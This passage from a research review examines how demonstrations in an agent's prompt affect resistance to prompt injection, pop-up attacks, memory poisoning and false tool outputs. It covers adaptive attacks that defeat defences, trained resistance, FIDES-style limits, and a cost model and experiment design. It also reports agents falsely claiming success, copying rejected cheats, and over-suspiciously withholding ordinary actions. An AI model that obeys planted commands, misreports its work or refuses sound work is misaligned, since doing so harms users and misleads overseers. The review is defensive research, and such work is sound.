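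### How much the examples themselves contribute

Most of these defences added several things at once, so their results don't show what the examples contributed. The late-placement test on Gemini 1.5 Flash comes closest to isolating their effect. The description alone lowered the attack success rate by 35 percentage points, and the version with one example of resisting was another 44 points lower. This is good evidence that an example can teach a model something that a description doesn't, though it comes from one model and one kind of attack. When placed in the system prompt, the description had almost no effect and the examples lowered the rate by at most nine points.

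The content of the examples also seems to have mattered. Four examples of a model obeying a planted command had little effect, even though the defence presented them as mistakes. Such examples could even do harm if an agent sees them without being told they are mistakes. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) cites earlier work in which an agent that remembered a successful attack became markedly easier to attack. It also describes a useful test that gives an agent a memory of a failed attack, a memory of a successful one, or both in either order.

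On BIPIA, Yi and colleagues removed the examples and the written reminder separately when testing GPT-3.5 Turbo. Removing either one made attacks succeed more often, and removing the examples had the larger effect. But changing the format of the conversation worked better than adding examples. For this test, they put the document in an earlier turn and the user's instruction in the latest one, and kept the reminder. Attack success fell to 20.6% for GPT-4 and 10.2% for Vicuna-13B, and the format change also beat the examples on the other two models. A score for how much of the correct answer appeared in GPT-4's responses to clean documents fell from 0.70 to 0.66 with the examples but rose to 0.72 with the new format.

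The computer-agent trial leaves more doubt about the role of examples. A plain instruction to ignore pop-ups lowered attack success only from 58.3% to 53.8%, which Yang, Ci and Shou take as evidence that agents learn caution better from examples than from instructions. But their demonstrations, which lowered it to 5.1%, also made the agent write a risk check before acting. The plain instruction did not, and they never tested the check without examples, so the check may account for much of the drop. Instructions to verify tool outputs had only modest effects in the benchmarks of factual reliance, but they might work better against pop-ups, because a suspicious window is easier to spot than a plausible wrong number.

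Further tests varied parts of the defence, using examples that closely matched the attack unless the table says otherwise:

| Version of the defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| One defensive example | 2.2% |
| Two defensive examples | 4.7% |
| Three defensive examples | 0.3% |
| Three examples of unfamiliar pop-ups | 6.4% |
| Plan written before the risk check | 5.7% |
| Risk check written before the plan | 0.3% |

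One defensive example was nearly enough, whereas many-shot jailbreaking took hundreds of examples to work consistently. The defensive example may have done more to show the agent what kind of response to write, which takes only one example, than to teach it through repeated evidence that pop-ups are dangerous.

The order of the response affected the result because a model writes one word after another, so a risk check written after the plan can end up justifying it. In one failure, the agent planned to click the pop-up, then described it as atypical in the risk check but justified the click as part of the task. Still, even with the plan first, attacks succeeded in only 5.7% of cases, so either the examples improved the plan itself or the agent often changed its plan before acting.

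Checking first may have led the agent to complete fewer tasks. Under attack, it completed 44.4% of its tasks when it checked first and 49.2% when it planned first. Yang, Ci and Shou do not discuss this difference, which could be due to chance.

The defence also held up fairly well against pop-ups that differed from those in the examples in appearance or in the kind of deception. But these were still pop-ups on a web page, and the 2026 trial suggests that what the agent learns is quite specific to its examples. The Qwen agent that saw only screenshots learned to dismiss requests to allow notifications or install a browser extension, which resembled the pop-ups in its examples. Even when attackers had tailored their pages to the defence, it protected login pages better than other pages, because its examples showed an agent refusing to enter a password. Plain warnings did not protect either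 version of the agent from the notification and extension requests, so the examples helped the screenshot-only version where warnings had not.

Examples can help an agent resist an attack without showing one. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a Llama-based agent that started with four ordinary, correct examples in its memory and then accumulated more records. An attacker inserted records meant to make the agent use the wrong ID. About 99% of them entered the memory, but the agent almost never acted on them when it retrieved three records at a time. Attacks succeeded more often when it retrieved up to ten.

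The paper attributes this result to the agent following the correct pattern in its examples instead of the planted instruction. If so, ordinary successful runs can make an agent harder to attack, contrary to what the argument against success filters implies. This protection probably depends on the new task being very similar to the examples, since their pattern would not show the agent how to handle an unfamiliar task. It would also do little to help the agent detect a false tool output, because the usual pattern is to use whatever number the tool returns.

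### Attackers who know about the defence

An adaptive attack is one optimised against the defence in use. Shi and colleagues used three automated methods to attack Gemini 2.0 in this way. The actor-critic method uses one component to revise a command and another to score it. Beam search looks for strings of characters that make the command work, even if they are meaningless to a person. TAP uses a model to repeatedly rewrite the command in ordinary language. The table compares attacks prepared against the undefended model with attacks prepared against each defence.

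| Defence and method | Prepared without the defence | Prepared against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, actor-critic | 46.2% | 59.8% |
| Examples, beam search | 34.4% | 66.6% |
| Examples, TAP | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Late warning, actor-critic | 5.8% | 8.4% |
| Late warning, beam search | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Late warning, TAP | 1.2% | 10.8% |

TAP made the examples nearly useless with 1,620 queries to the model. The late warning worked much better against TAP, although it contained no examples. It came after the retrieved text and told the model not to reveal the user's private information.

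Shi and colleagues attribute the difference between the two defences mainly to position, and the earlier tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash support this. But the late warning also named the exact harm that the test measured. A general warning about planted commands might have worked less well in the same position, and the specific warning could stop an agent from sharing information when the user wants it to.

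In the 2026 trial, the attacker knew what the examples contained and had up to ten attempts to revise each pop-up. The success rate against the agent that saw only screenshots rose from 36.9% to 69.8%. For the agent that also received a list of page elements, it rose from 90.9% to 95.2%.

The successful attack pages often worked unchanged on other models. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues took 133 pages that had succeeded against the screenshot-only agent despite its defensive examples, and showed them to agents built on two other models. On Gemma-4-12B, the attacks succeeded 92.0% of the time with the defensive examples and 99.2% without them. On Muse Glimmer, the rates were 82.7% and 97.7%. The examples still gave some protection, even though the pages were chosen because they had succeeded against the defence before.

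Other kinds of defence have fared no better. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight, including warnings, attack detectors and further training, but no demonstrations. Adaptive attacks succeeded against each of them more than half the time. One agent, built on Llama 3, had obeyed only 9% of ordinary planted commands with no defence, so a low success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence that an agent can resist a determined attacker. These attackers had full access to the models' parameters, and both models were small, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to what most attackers could achieve against a commercial agent.

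Adaptive tests are the right standard for defences against planted commands, because attackers can keep trying. They matter less for honest mistakes, because a supplier who gets a total wrong didn't choose the number to fool the agent. A defence that fails against an adaptive attacker could therefore still help an agent catch ordinary errors.

### When doing nothing counts as success

Some defences look better than they are because an agent can avoid an attack by doing very little. In one of the computer-agent tests, the attacker added a form field falsely labelled as the right place to enter the user's details. This is closer to a false tool output than to a command, since the agent may believe the label. Across three versions of the attack, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 41.5–42.7% to 3.5–17.0%.

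However, Yang, Ci and Shou counted a step as successful if the agent declined every option. They reasoned that the agent was right to reject both the real and false fields because it received them as a list, with nothing linking them to their positions on the page, and couldn't reliably tell which was real. This is a reasonable safety rule, but it leaves the form empty, and an agent that always declined would get a perfect score under attack. The defended agent didn't always decline, since its success rate on pages without an attack fell only from 87.7% to 84.8%.

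In the pop-up trial, the defence prevented clicks but did not help the agent complete more tasks, because the clicks had not been stopping it from finishing its work. The agent completed 40.3% of its tasks without pop-ups, 41.7% with them and 40.3% with both pop-ups and the defence. Preventing clicks is still worthwhile, because a single click on a real website might download malware.

An attack can fail even if the agent doesn't recognise the danger. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also tested 52 pages with an openly malicious pop-up and a download button. The defence cut the attack success rate against the screenshot-only agent from 82.7% to zero. But on 18 of those pages, the agent's first click landed inside the pop-up and missed the button. If any click inside the pop-up had counted as a successful attack, the success rate would have been 35%.

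Empty responses create a similar problem. Gemini 1.5 Flash returned nothing in 14.6% of actor-critic trials with the examples, up from 7.8% without them. An empty response can't leak a passport number, so some of the small drop in attack success may have come from the model failing to answer. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out an attack under the default prompt, but it also often held back from financial actions when a request lacked details. The researchers therefore told it to act without asking for clarification, which made the trials a fairer test of whether it resisted the attack.

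### Training on examples of resistance

Developers who can change a model's parameters can train it on defensive examples instead of putting them in the prompt. Yi and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same models. They trained Vicuna on documents that contained planted commands, paired with answers that GPT-4 had written from clean copies of the same documents. They also added special markers around each document. They tested it on types of commands that were not in the training data.

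| Model | No defence | Examples in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.4% | 8.9% | 0.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 15.3% | 16.6% | 0.5% |

Training worked far better than examples, at least against these fixed commands. It had little effect on Vicuna-7B's general ability, but Vicuna-13B's score on a conversation test fell from 5.2 to 4.6. It fell to 1.7 when training used the short answers supplied with the original datasets, so examples of resisting attacks can evidently teach other habits too, including bad ones.

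Google DeepMind used a similar method for Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues collected commands that had succeeded against the model, then used the late warning to produce responses that resisted them. A classifier kept only responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the command. This filter also selected for success, but every case contained an attack, so a response could pass only by resisting one.

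The training looked very effective against old attacks. Commands optimised against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. New attacks prepared against Gemini 2.5 gave a more mixed picture:

| Task and method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
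| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may be why TAP remained so effective in the calendar task. Resistance to beam search did carry over to the calendar task, so the model had learned more than how to handle one tool. Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways, and Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater general ability made it easier to persuade with natural language. The comparison therefore can't show exactly how much the training contributed.

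Adding the late warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success in the calendar task from 94.6% to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 with the same warning. The warning reduced the attack's success much more than training did. Reminders added little to Guo and colleagues' trained GPT-5-Mini, but that model already resisted most attacks, while Gemini 2.5 was still highly vulnerable without the warning. Neither group tested defensive demonstrations on its trained model.

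## Choosing demonstrations that model appropriate scepticism

Researchers wrote most of the defensive demonstrations in those trials by hand, to resist a particular attack. A developer usually starts with a pool of past runs and wants demonstrations that make the agent less credulous without making it less useful. The steps below are a reasonable way to choose them, but some have better evidence than others. "Tested" means someone has tried the step with examples in a prompt and measured the result. "Inferred" means results from another setting support it, and "untested" means only argument supports it.

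| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Record whether each tool output was sound | Inferred |
| 2. Discard runs that succeeded by luck | Inferred, with some evidence against |
| 3. Add contrast pairs | Tested on text labelling, untested with tools |
| 4. Include sound outputs that the agent simply uses | Inferred |
| 5. Show the reason for each check | Tested on text labelling, inferred for tools |
| 6. State where each lesson applies | Untested on its own |
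| 7. Try different positions in the prompt | Tested |
| 8. Score whole sets on tools they don't show | Tested for task success, untested for trust |

### Auditing the runs

A success label doesn't record whether the tool outputs were correct. For practice tasks with known answers, a script can compare each output with the reference data. For other tasks, someone has to check a sample by hand. The agent's own account can't replace these checks, because agents sometimes claim success on tasks they have failed, which *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* calls false success.

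A developer can learn more about a stored run by replaying it with a different tool output, much as Luo and Peng swapped correct sources for wrong ones to audit benchmarks. For example, the agent may have correctly reported a supplier's total of £2,800 in the original run. If the mail tool returns £3,800 in the replay and the agent reports that instead, its original success depended on the email being right.

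Repeating the task is an easier way to test for luck. In Cao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 solved 79% of retail tasks on an average attempt, but only 58% on all four attempts. With one randomly chosen successful run in the prompt, Gupta and colleagues' agent solved 58.9% of tasks, but only 43.5% reliably across repeated runs. However, repetition can't detect the kind of luck that matters most here. An agent that never checks totals will succeed every time if the total is always right, so only the replay would reveal the missing check.

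Runs that contain a planted command need a similar check. If the agent ignored the command only because it was irrelevant to the task, the run does not demonstrate how to recognise a planted command.

Lessons from lucky successes did almost no harm in Nakayashiki's tests, so discarding lucky runs may matter less than it seems. A developer with limited time should probably spend it on contrast pairs.

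### A contrast pair for the supplier's email

A contrast pair is two near-identical demonstrations, one with a sound tool output that the agent uses and one with an unsound output that it doesn't. A pair should vary only one of the email's two faults, so that the model can tell which difference matters. This pair varies the total:

| | Sound email | Unsound email |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find out what the user owes the supplier. | Find out what the user owes the supplier. |
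| Tool output | Items: £1,200, £900, £700. Total: £2,800. | Items: £1,200, £900, £700. Total: £3,800. |
| Agent's check | The items add up to £2,800, which matches the total. | The items add up to £2,800, but the total is £3,800. Either the total is wrong or an item is missing. |
| Agent's answer | You owe £2,800. | The items come to £2,800, but the email asks for £3,800. Please ask the supplier about the difference before you pay. |
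| Scope | Add up the items when an email lists them and states a total. | Add up the items when an email lists them and states a total. |

Both halves include the check, so the model doesn't learn that checking always uncovers a fault. The answer to the sound email doesn't mention the check, because the user doesn't need to hear about it.

In a pair for the planted command, the emails would differ only in the forwarding line, and the agent would give the same answer to both. *RAISED* applies this principle by taking the same run with and without a planted command and training the model to respond to both as it originally responded to the clean one. On *AgentDojo*, this cut the attack success rate of a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0% and lowered ordinary task success by one percentage point. A few pairs in a prompt may well have a much weaker effect than this training.

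*Comparable Demonstrations are Important in In-Context Learning* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test of contrast pairs in a prompt. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to label reviews as positive or negative. They made each pair by changing as few words in a review as possible to reverse its label, such as "like" to "hate". The table shows the model's accuracy with 12 example film reviews in the prompt.

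| Choice of examples | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.6% | 91.0% | 85.4% |
| Most similar to the new review | 96.3% | 83.8% | 81.6% |
| Contrast pairs | 95.4% | 94.4% | 90.8% |

The pairs made almost no difference on film reviews but helped on the less familiar kinds, where choosing by similarity, a common way to choose agents' demonstrations, did worst. On a harder task, judging how one sentence bears on another, pairs improved accuracy on unfamiliar data by only about two points. Applying these results to tool outputs is also a large step, because "hate" is a visible clue, whereas £3,800 is wrong only in relation to the other numbers. When Yang and colleagues trained models on runs in which an agent resisted false outputs, adoption of false outputs did not fall reliably.

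Fan and colleagues also showed GPT-3.5 four examples and asked what instruction would produce them. Sometimes it gave a rule that was too narrow, such as judging reviews of comedies. Contrast pairs led to better descriptions. A developer could use the same check by asking a model what rule the demonstrations suggest. An answer like "query large totals" would reveal a problem early, though a model may not follow the rule it describes.

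A pool of successful runs may contain too few wrong tool outputs to build the pairs for this step. At the rates assumed in the earlier worked example, a pool of 141 successful runs like Gupta and colleagues' would contain only one or two. A developer can make more by altering the tool output in a good run and replaying the run from that point. If the agent handles the altered output badly, the developer can write a better response.

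Successful runs also contain small failures, such as a poor search that the agent later corrects. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) compared notes based on these local failures, on local successes, and on both, using a GPT-5.5 agent and 720 tasks per condition:

| Notes in the prompt | Needed tools found | Turns per task | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
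| From failures | 81.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| From successes | 78.7% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| From both | 81.1% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

Notes from failures helped the agent find more of the tools it needed, and notes from successes helped it finish sooner, but the three kinds of notes did not differ clearly in final accuracy. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) similarly found that lessons from failures helped most on search tasks, while lessons from successes helped most on tasks that involve taking actions. Failures are therefore worth collecting, but a bad tool call in the GPT-5.5 experiment returned an error message, so developers would still have to find or create examples of silent errors like the supplier's total.

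A failed run is best rewritten as an example of good handling rather than shown as it happened, because Vaid's agents sometimes copied cheats even when those cheats were marked as rejected.

### Sound outputs and unnecessary suspicion

Examples of bad tool outputs could make an agent suspicious of everything, just as notes about rigour led models to reject sound arguments. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, using questions, some of which had no answer, for instance because they rested on a false premise. On one dataset, a written hint about such questions raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of acceptable responses to them from 65.3% to 87.0%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 64.3% to 51.2%.

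Notes from the agents' own past runs had a milder effect. Averaged over four memory methods and two datasets, they improved DeepSeek's responses to unanswerable questions by 11.3 points and lowered its accuracy on answerable ones by 2.1. For Qwen3-235B, the gain was only 2.9 points and the loss was 2.5, so whether the trade-off is worthwhile can depend on the model.

Suspicion can also stop an agent from finishing its job. In an example from *RAISED*, a user asks an agent to change a password. The change requires a verification code, which the agent can get from a tool. The original model uses the code, while a model trained to resist planted commands asks the user for it, even though it was told to complete the task alone.

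Marking data as doubtful may not help either. In a small exploratory test, Bronder wrapped a record in extra fields, one of which marked it as unchecked. Claude Opus 5 adopted a false code from the wrapped record in 15 of 24 trials, compared with 14 of 24 for the plain record. But when the code was correct, it used the wrapped record in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 for the plain one.

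If the set contained only contrast pairs, half of its tool outputs would be wrong. It should therefore also include runs in which the agent uses a sound output without comment, and at least one in which it follows a tool's instruction because the user has authorised it. For a set of eight, one pair and six ordinary successes would be a sensible starting point, but nobody seems to have tested this ratio.

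### Reasons, scope and position

A written reason gives the model a procedure it can repeat when it states a specific check, such as "the items add up to £2,800", rather than an impression, such as "this email looks suspicious". In Si and colleagues' labelling test, one-line explanations taught an unnatural rule better than unambiguous examples did. The demonstration also has to show the agent acting on what it finds, which Yang and colleagues' models often failed to do.

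Stating a lesson's scope may not be enough to prevent its misuse. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 355 cases in which an agent with a memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without one. An AI judge traced 52% of these failures to a stored lesson that the agent had followed. The lesson was wrong in 70 cases and valid but didn't fit the task in 41. In one version of the memory, every lesson stated when it applied, yet 11 of that version's 62 failures came from using a lesson outside its scope.

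Lee and colleagues had more success by linking each lesson to the run it came from and prompting the agent to consult that run when in doubt. This lowered the failure rate from 6.5% to 4.5% on tasks the agent usually solved, and halved the number of failures due to wrong or misplaced lessons. Whole demonstrations have a similar advantage over detached rules because they include the circumstances in which a check made sense.

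Position needs testing for each application, because late examples protected Gemini better but made its summaries worse.

### Scoring whole sets

Developers should score a whole set of demonstrations together, because one example may strengthen or weaken the effect of another. The test should also include tools that the demonstrations don't show. Gupta and colleagues measured task success this way on 417 harder tasks that involved unfamiliar apps. The agent solved 38.7% of them with two selected runs and 33.6% with one handwritten run. It is unknown whether scepticism carries over to unfamiliar tools in the same way.

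The test tasks should come in pairs too, and the agent should pass only if it gets both halves right. Chu and Huang gave models 36 pairs of histories with an unreliable partner. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its decision in all 36 pairs, but it made the best decision in both halves of only 31. In one pair, it chose a protective contract after the partner had succeeded and an even more protective one after the partner had failed. Similarly, an agent that questions a correct total and refuses to discuss a wrong one is responding to the difference between them, but it handles both totals badly.

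Some failures that seem to be caused by a new set of demonstrations will be due to chance. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved. A developer needs such a rerun before blaming the demonstrations.

### Choosing by expected cost

Several scores still have to become one decision. The expected cost that Chu and Huang calculated for single actions has a simple counterpart for a set of demonstrations $S$:

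$$L(S)=n_c k_c(1-u_S)+n_w k_w a_S+n_p k_p o_S.$$

The three terms cover clean tasks, tasks with a wrong tool output, and tasks with a planted command. For each kind of task, $n$ is the number of tasks and $k$ is the penalty for each failure. Given demonstration set $S$, the agent succeeds on a share $u_S$ of clean tasks, adopts a share $a_S$ of wrong outputs, and obeys a share $o_S$ of planted commands.

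Suppose 979 of 1,000 tasks are clean, 20 have a wrong output and one has a planted command. The penalty is 1 for failing a clean task, 5 for adopting a wrong output and 500 for obeying a planted command. Set A contains only successful runs, set B includes contrast pairs and set C contains only warnings. All the figures are assumptions, though set A's 60% adoption rate is realistic for web search, where Yang and colleagues measured an average of 68%.

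| Set | Clean success | Adoption | Obedience | Cost of failed clean tasks | Cost of wrong outputs | Cost of commands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 20% | 97.9 | 60 | 100 | 257.9 |
| B | 88% | 35% | 8% | 117.5 | 35 | 40 | 192.5 |
| C | 78% | 20% | 5% | 215.4 | 20 | 25 | 260.4 |

B's total loss is a quarter lower than A's because its additional failures are minor. A developer who looked only at success would still choose A. Even if every rejected wrong output and every ignored command counted as a success, A would succeed on about 890 tasks and B on about 875.

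The choice between A and B is fairly robust. With the other figures fixed, B is cheaper whenever

$$5k_w+0.12k_p>19.6.$$

At $k_w=5$, B is still better even if obeyed commands have zero cost. A is better only if both kinds of mistake have low costs, for example 1 and 100, or if both are less than about a quarter as common as assumed. The more serious doubt is whether contrast pairs work. If they had no effect on trust, B's cost would be about 277 and A would be the better choice. B breaks even if it achieves just 23% of its assumed reductions in adoption and obedience.

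C becomes the best choice if obeying a command costs more than about 2,760, or if at least six in 1,000 tasks contain one. An agent that handles strangers' emails and can make payments might meet either condition. Wrong outputs may also cost more than 5 when later steps depend on them. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation, and their accuracy fell from about 98% to 20–26% when both tools returned false results.

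Developers should decide how heavily to weigh each type of error before they see the results, because the weights can determine which prompt scores higher. Tan and colleagues' combined score weights answerable questions at 0.7 and unanswerable ones at 0.3. The written hint lowered DeepSeek's combined score from 64.6 to 61.9. With the weights reversed, the hint would have raised it from 65.0 to 76.3.

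Estimating the rates also requires enough trials. A natural sample would contain one planted command in 1,000 tasks, so the test should include many more, and the formula can then weight them. At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, distinguishing 60% adoption from 35% takes about 60 trials per set, and distinguishing 20% obedience from 8% takes about 130. Distinguishing 90% clean success from 88% takes about 3,800, although running both sets on the same tasks reduces this. The harm scepticism does to ordinary work is therefore harder to measure than its benefit.

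### Attackers who adapt, and limits outside the model

The assumed obedience rates could be far too low against an attacker who knows about the demonstrations, since adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 98% of the time despite its defensive examples. Attackers can also write injections that don't look like attacks. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) used professional emails that differed only in a clause asserting authority, and a standard detector could barely distinguish them. Whether an agent should act on such a clause depends on what the user has authorised, so a demonstration that includes one must also include the user's request.

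If the agent obeyed 90% of planted commands with all three sets, the total loss would be about 608 for A, 602 for B and 685 for C. The commands would account for 450 of each total, whichever set was used. This is a good argument for limits outside the model, which restrict what an agent can do even when an attacker fools it.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes one such system, FIDES. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted, and as public or private, and the labels stay with the content through later tool calls. Before a tool runs, ordinary software compares the labels with that tool's rules. The mail tool would label the text of the supplier's email untrusted. If the developer had set the forwarding tool to refuse untrusted content, FIDES would block the attempt to forward the mailbox or ask a person to approve it.

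Suppose such a system blocked 95% of the commands that agents tried to obey, and agents obeyed at the original rates. A would then cost 163, B 155 and C 237. A with the limits would cost less than B without them, so the limits should provide most of the protection against planted commands. However, they would also block some legitimate work. Under FIDES, once an untrusted email enters the context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes it, so FIDES could also block a user's genuine request to forward something. If that made more than about 30 extra clean tasks fail per 1,000, B without the limits would cost less.

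FIDES was still experimental when it was released in May 2026, and by default it treats the output of any unlabelled tool as trusted. It also doesn't stop the agent from repeating the supplier's wrong total, because giving the user a number isn't a restricted action. When good limits are in place, demonstrations are mainly needed to teach an agent when to believe its tools.

### The missing experiment

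To run the comparison that nobody seems to have published, researchers could have one agent produce a single pool of runs, some with altered tool outputs, and draw sets of eight demonstrations of similar total length from it. They would compare these conditions:

| In the prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | Shows the model's existing level of trust |
| Unrelated text of the same length | Shows the effect of a longer prompt |
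| Random runs, whatever their outcome | Shows the effect of demonstrations without a success filter |
| Successful runs | Shows the effect of the usual filter |
| Successful runs, including some well-handled errors | Shows the effect of seeing tools fail |
| The same, with the errors arranged in contrast pairs | Shows the effect of a close comparison |

Each test task would have four versions: one with a sound tool output, one with a false output, one with a planted command, and one with an instruction that the user has authorised the agent to follow. Half of the tasks would use tools absent from the demonstrations. The researchers would measure adoption, override and attack success rates, and task success on the sound and authorised versions. An AI judge could score adoption, since Yang and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels in 98.5% of 200 audited search cases.

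Several sets per rule are essential. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) tested models on extracting information from forms, with three examples in each prompt, and found that results varied even among sets drawn by the same strategy. The analysis should therefore separate the effect of the rule from that of the particular set and task:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_{\text{rule}}+u_{\text{set}}+v_{\text{task}},$$

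where $P$ is the probability of adopting a false output or obeying a command. More tasks can't make up for too few sets. If adoption rates varied between sets with a standard deviation of ten points, then with ten sets per rule the difference between two rules would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, however many tasks the researchers ran. They could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. With 100 tasks, this design takes 24,000 runs per model, so short tasks like the supplier's email would be the practical choice.

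The researchers should also interleave the conditions in time. Bronder repeated one condition four days later and saw adoption of the false code fall from 14 to 7 of 24 trials, which could be due to chance or a change in the service. If the researchers tested one selection rule on Monday and another on Friday, they might mistake such a shift for an effect of the rule.

If successful runs raised adoption above the levels seen with no demonstrations and with unrelated text, that would directly support the central claim. If random runs raised adoption just as much, and runs with well-handled errors did not, the problem would be the absence of visible tool failures rather than the success filter. If the rules made no difference to either kind of trust, developers could choose demonstrations for task success alone and look for other protections.
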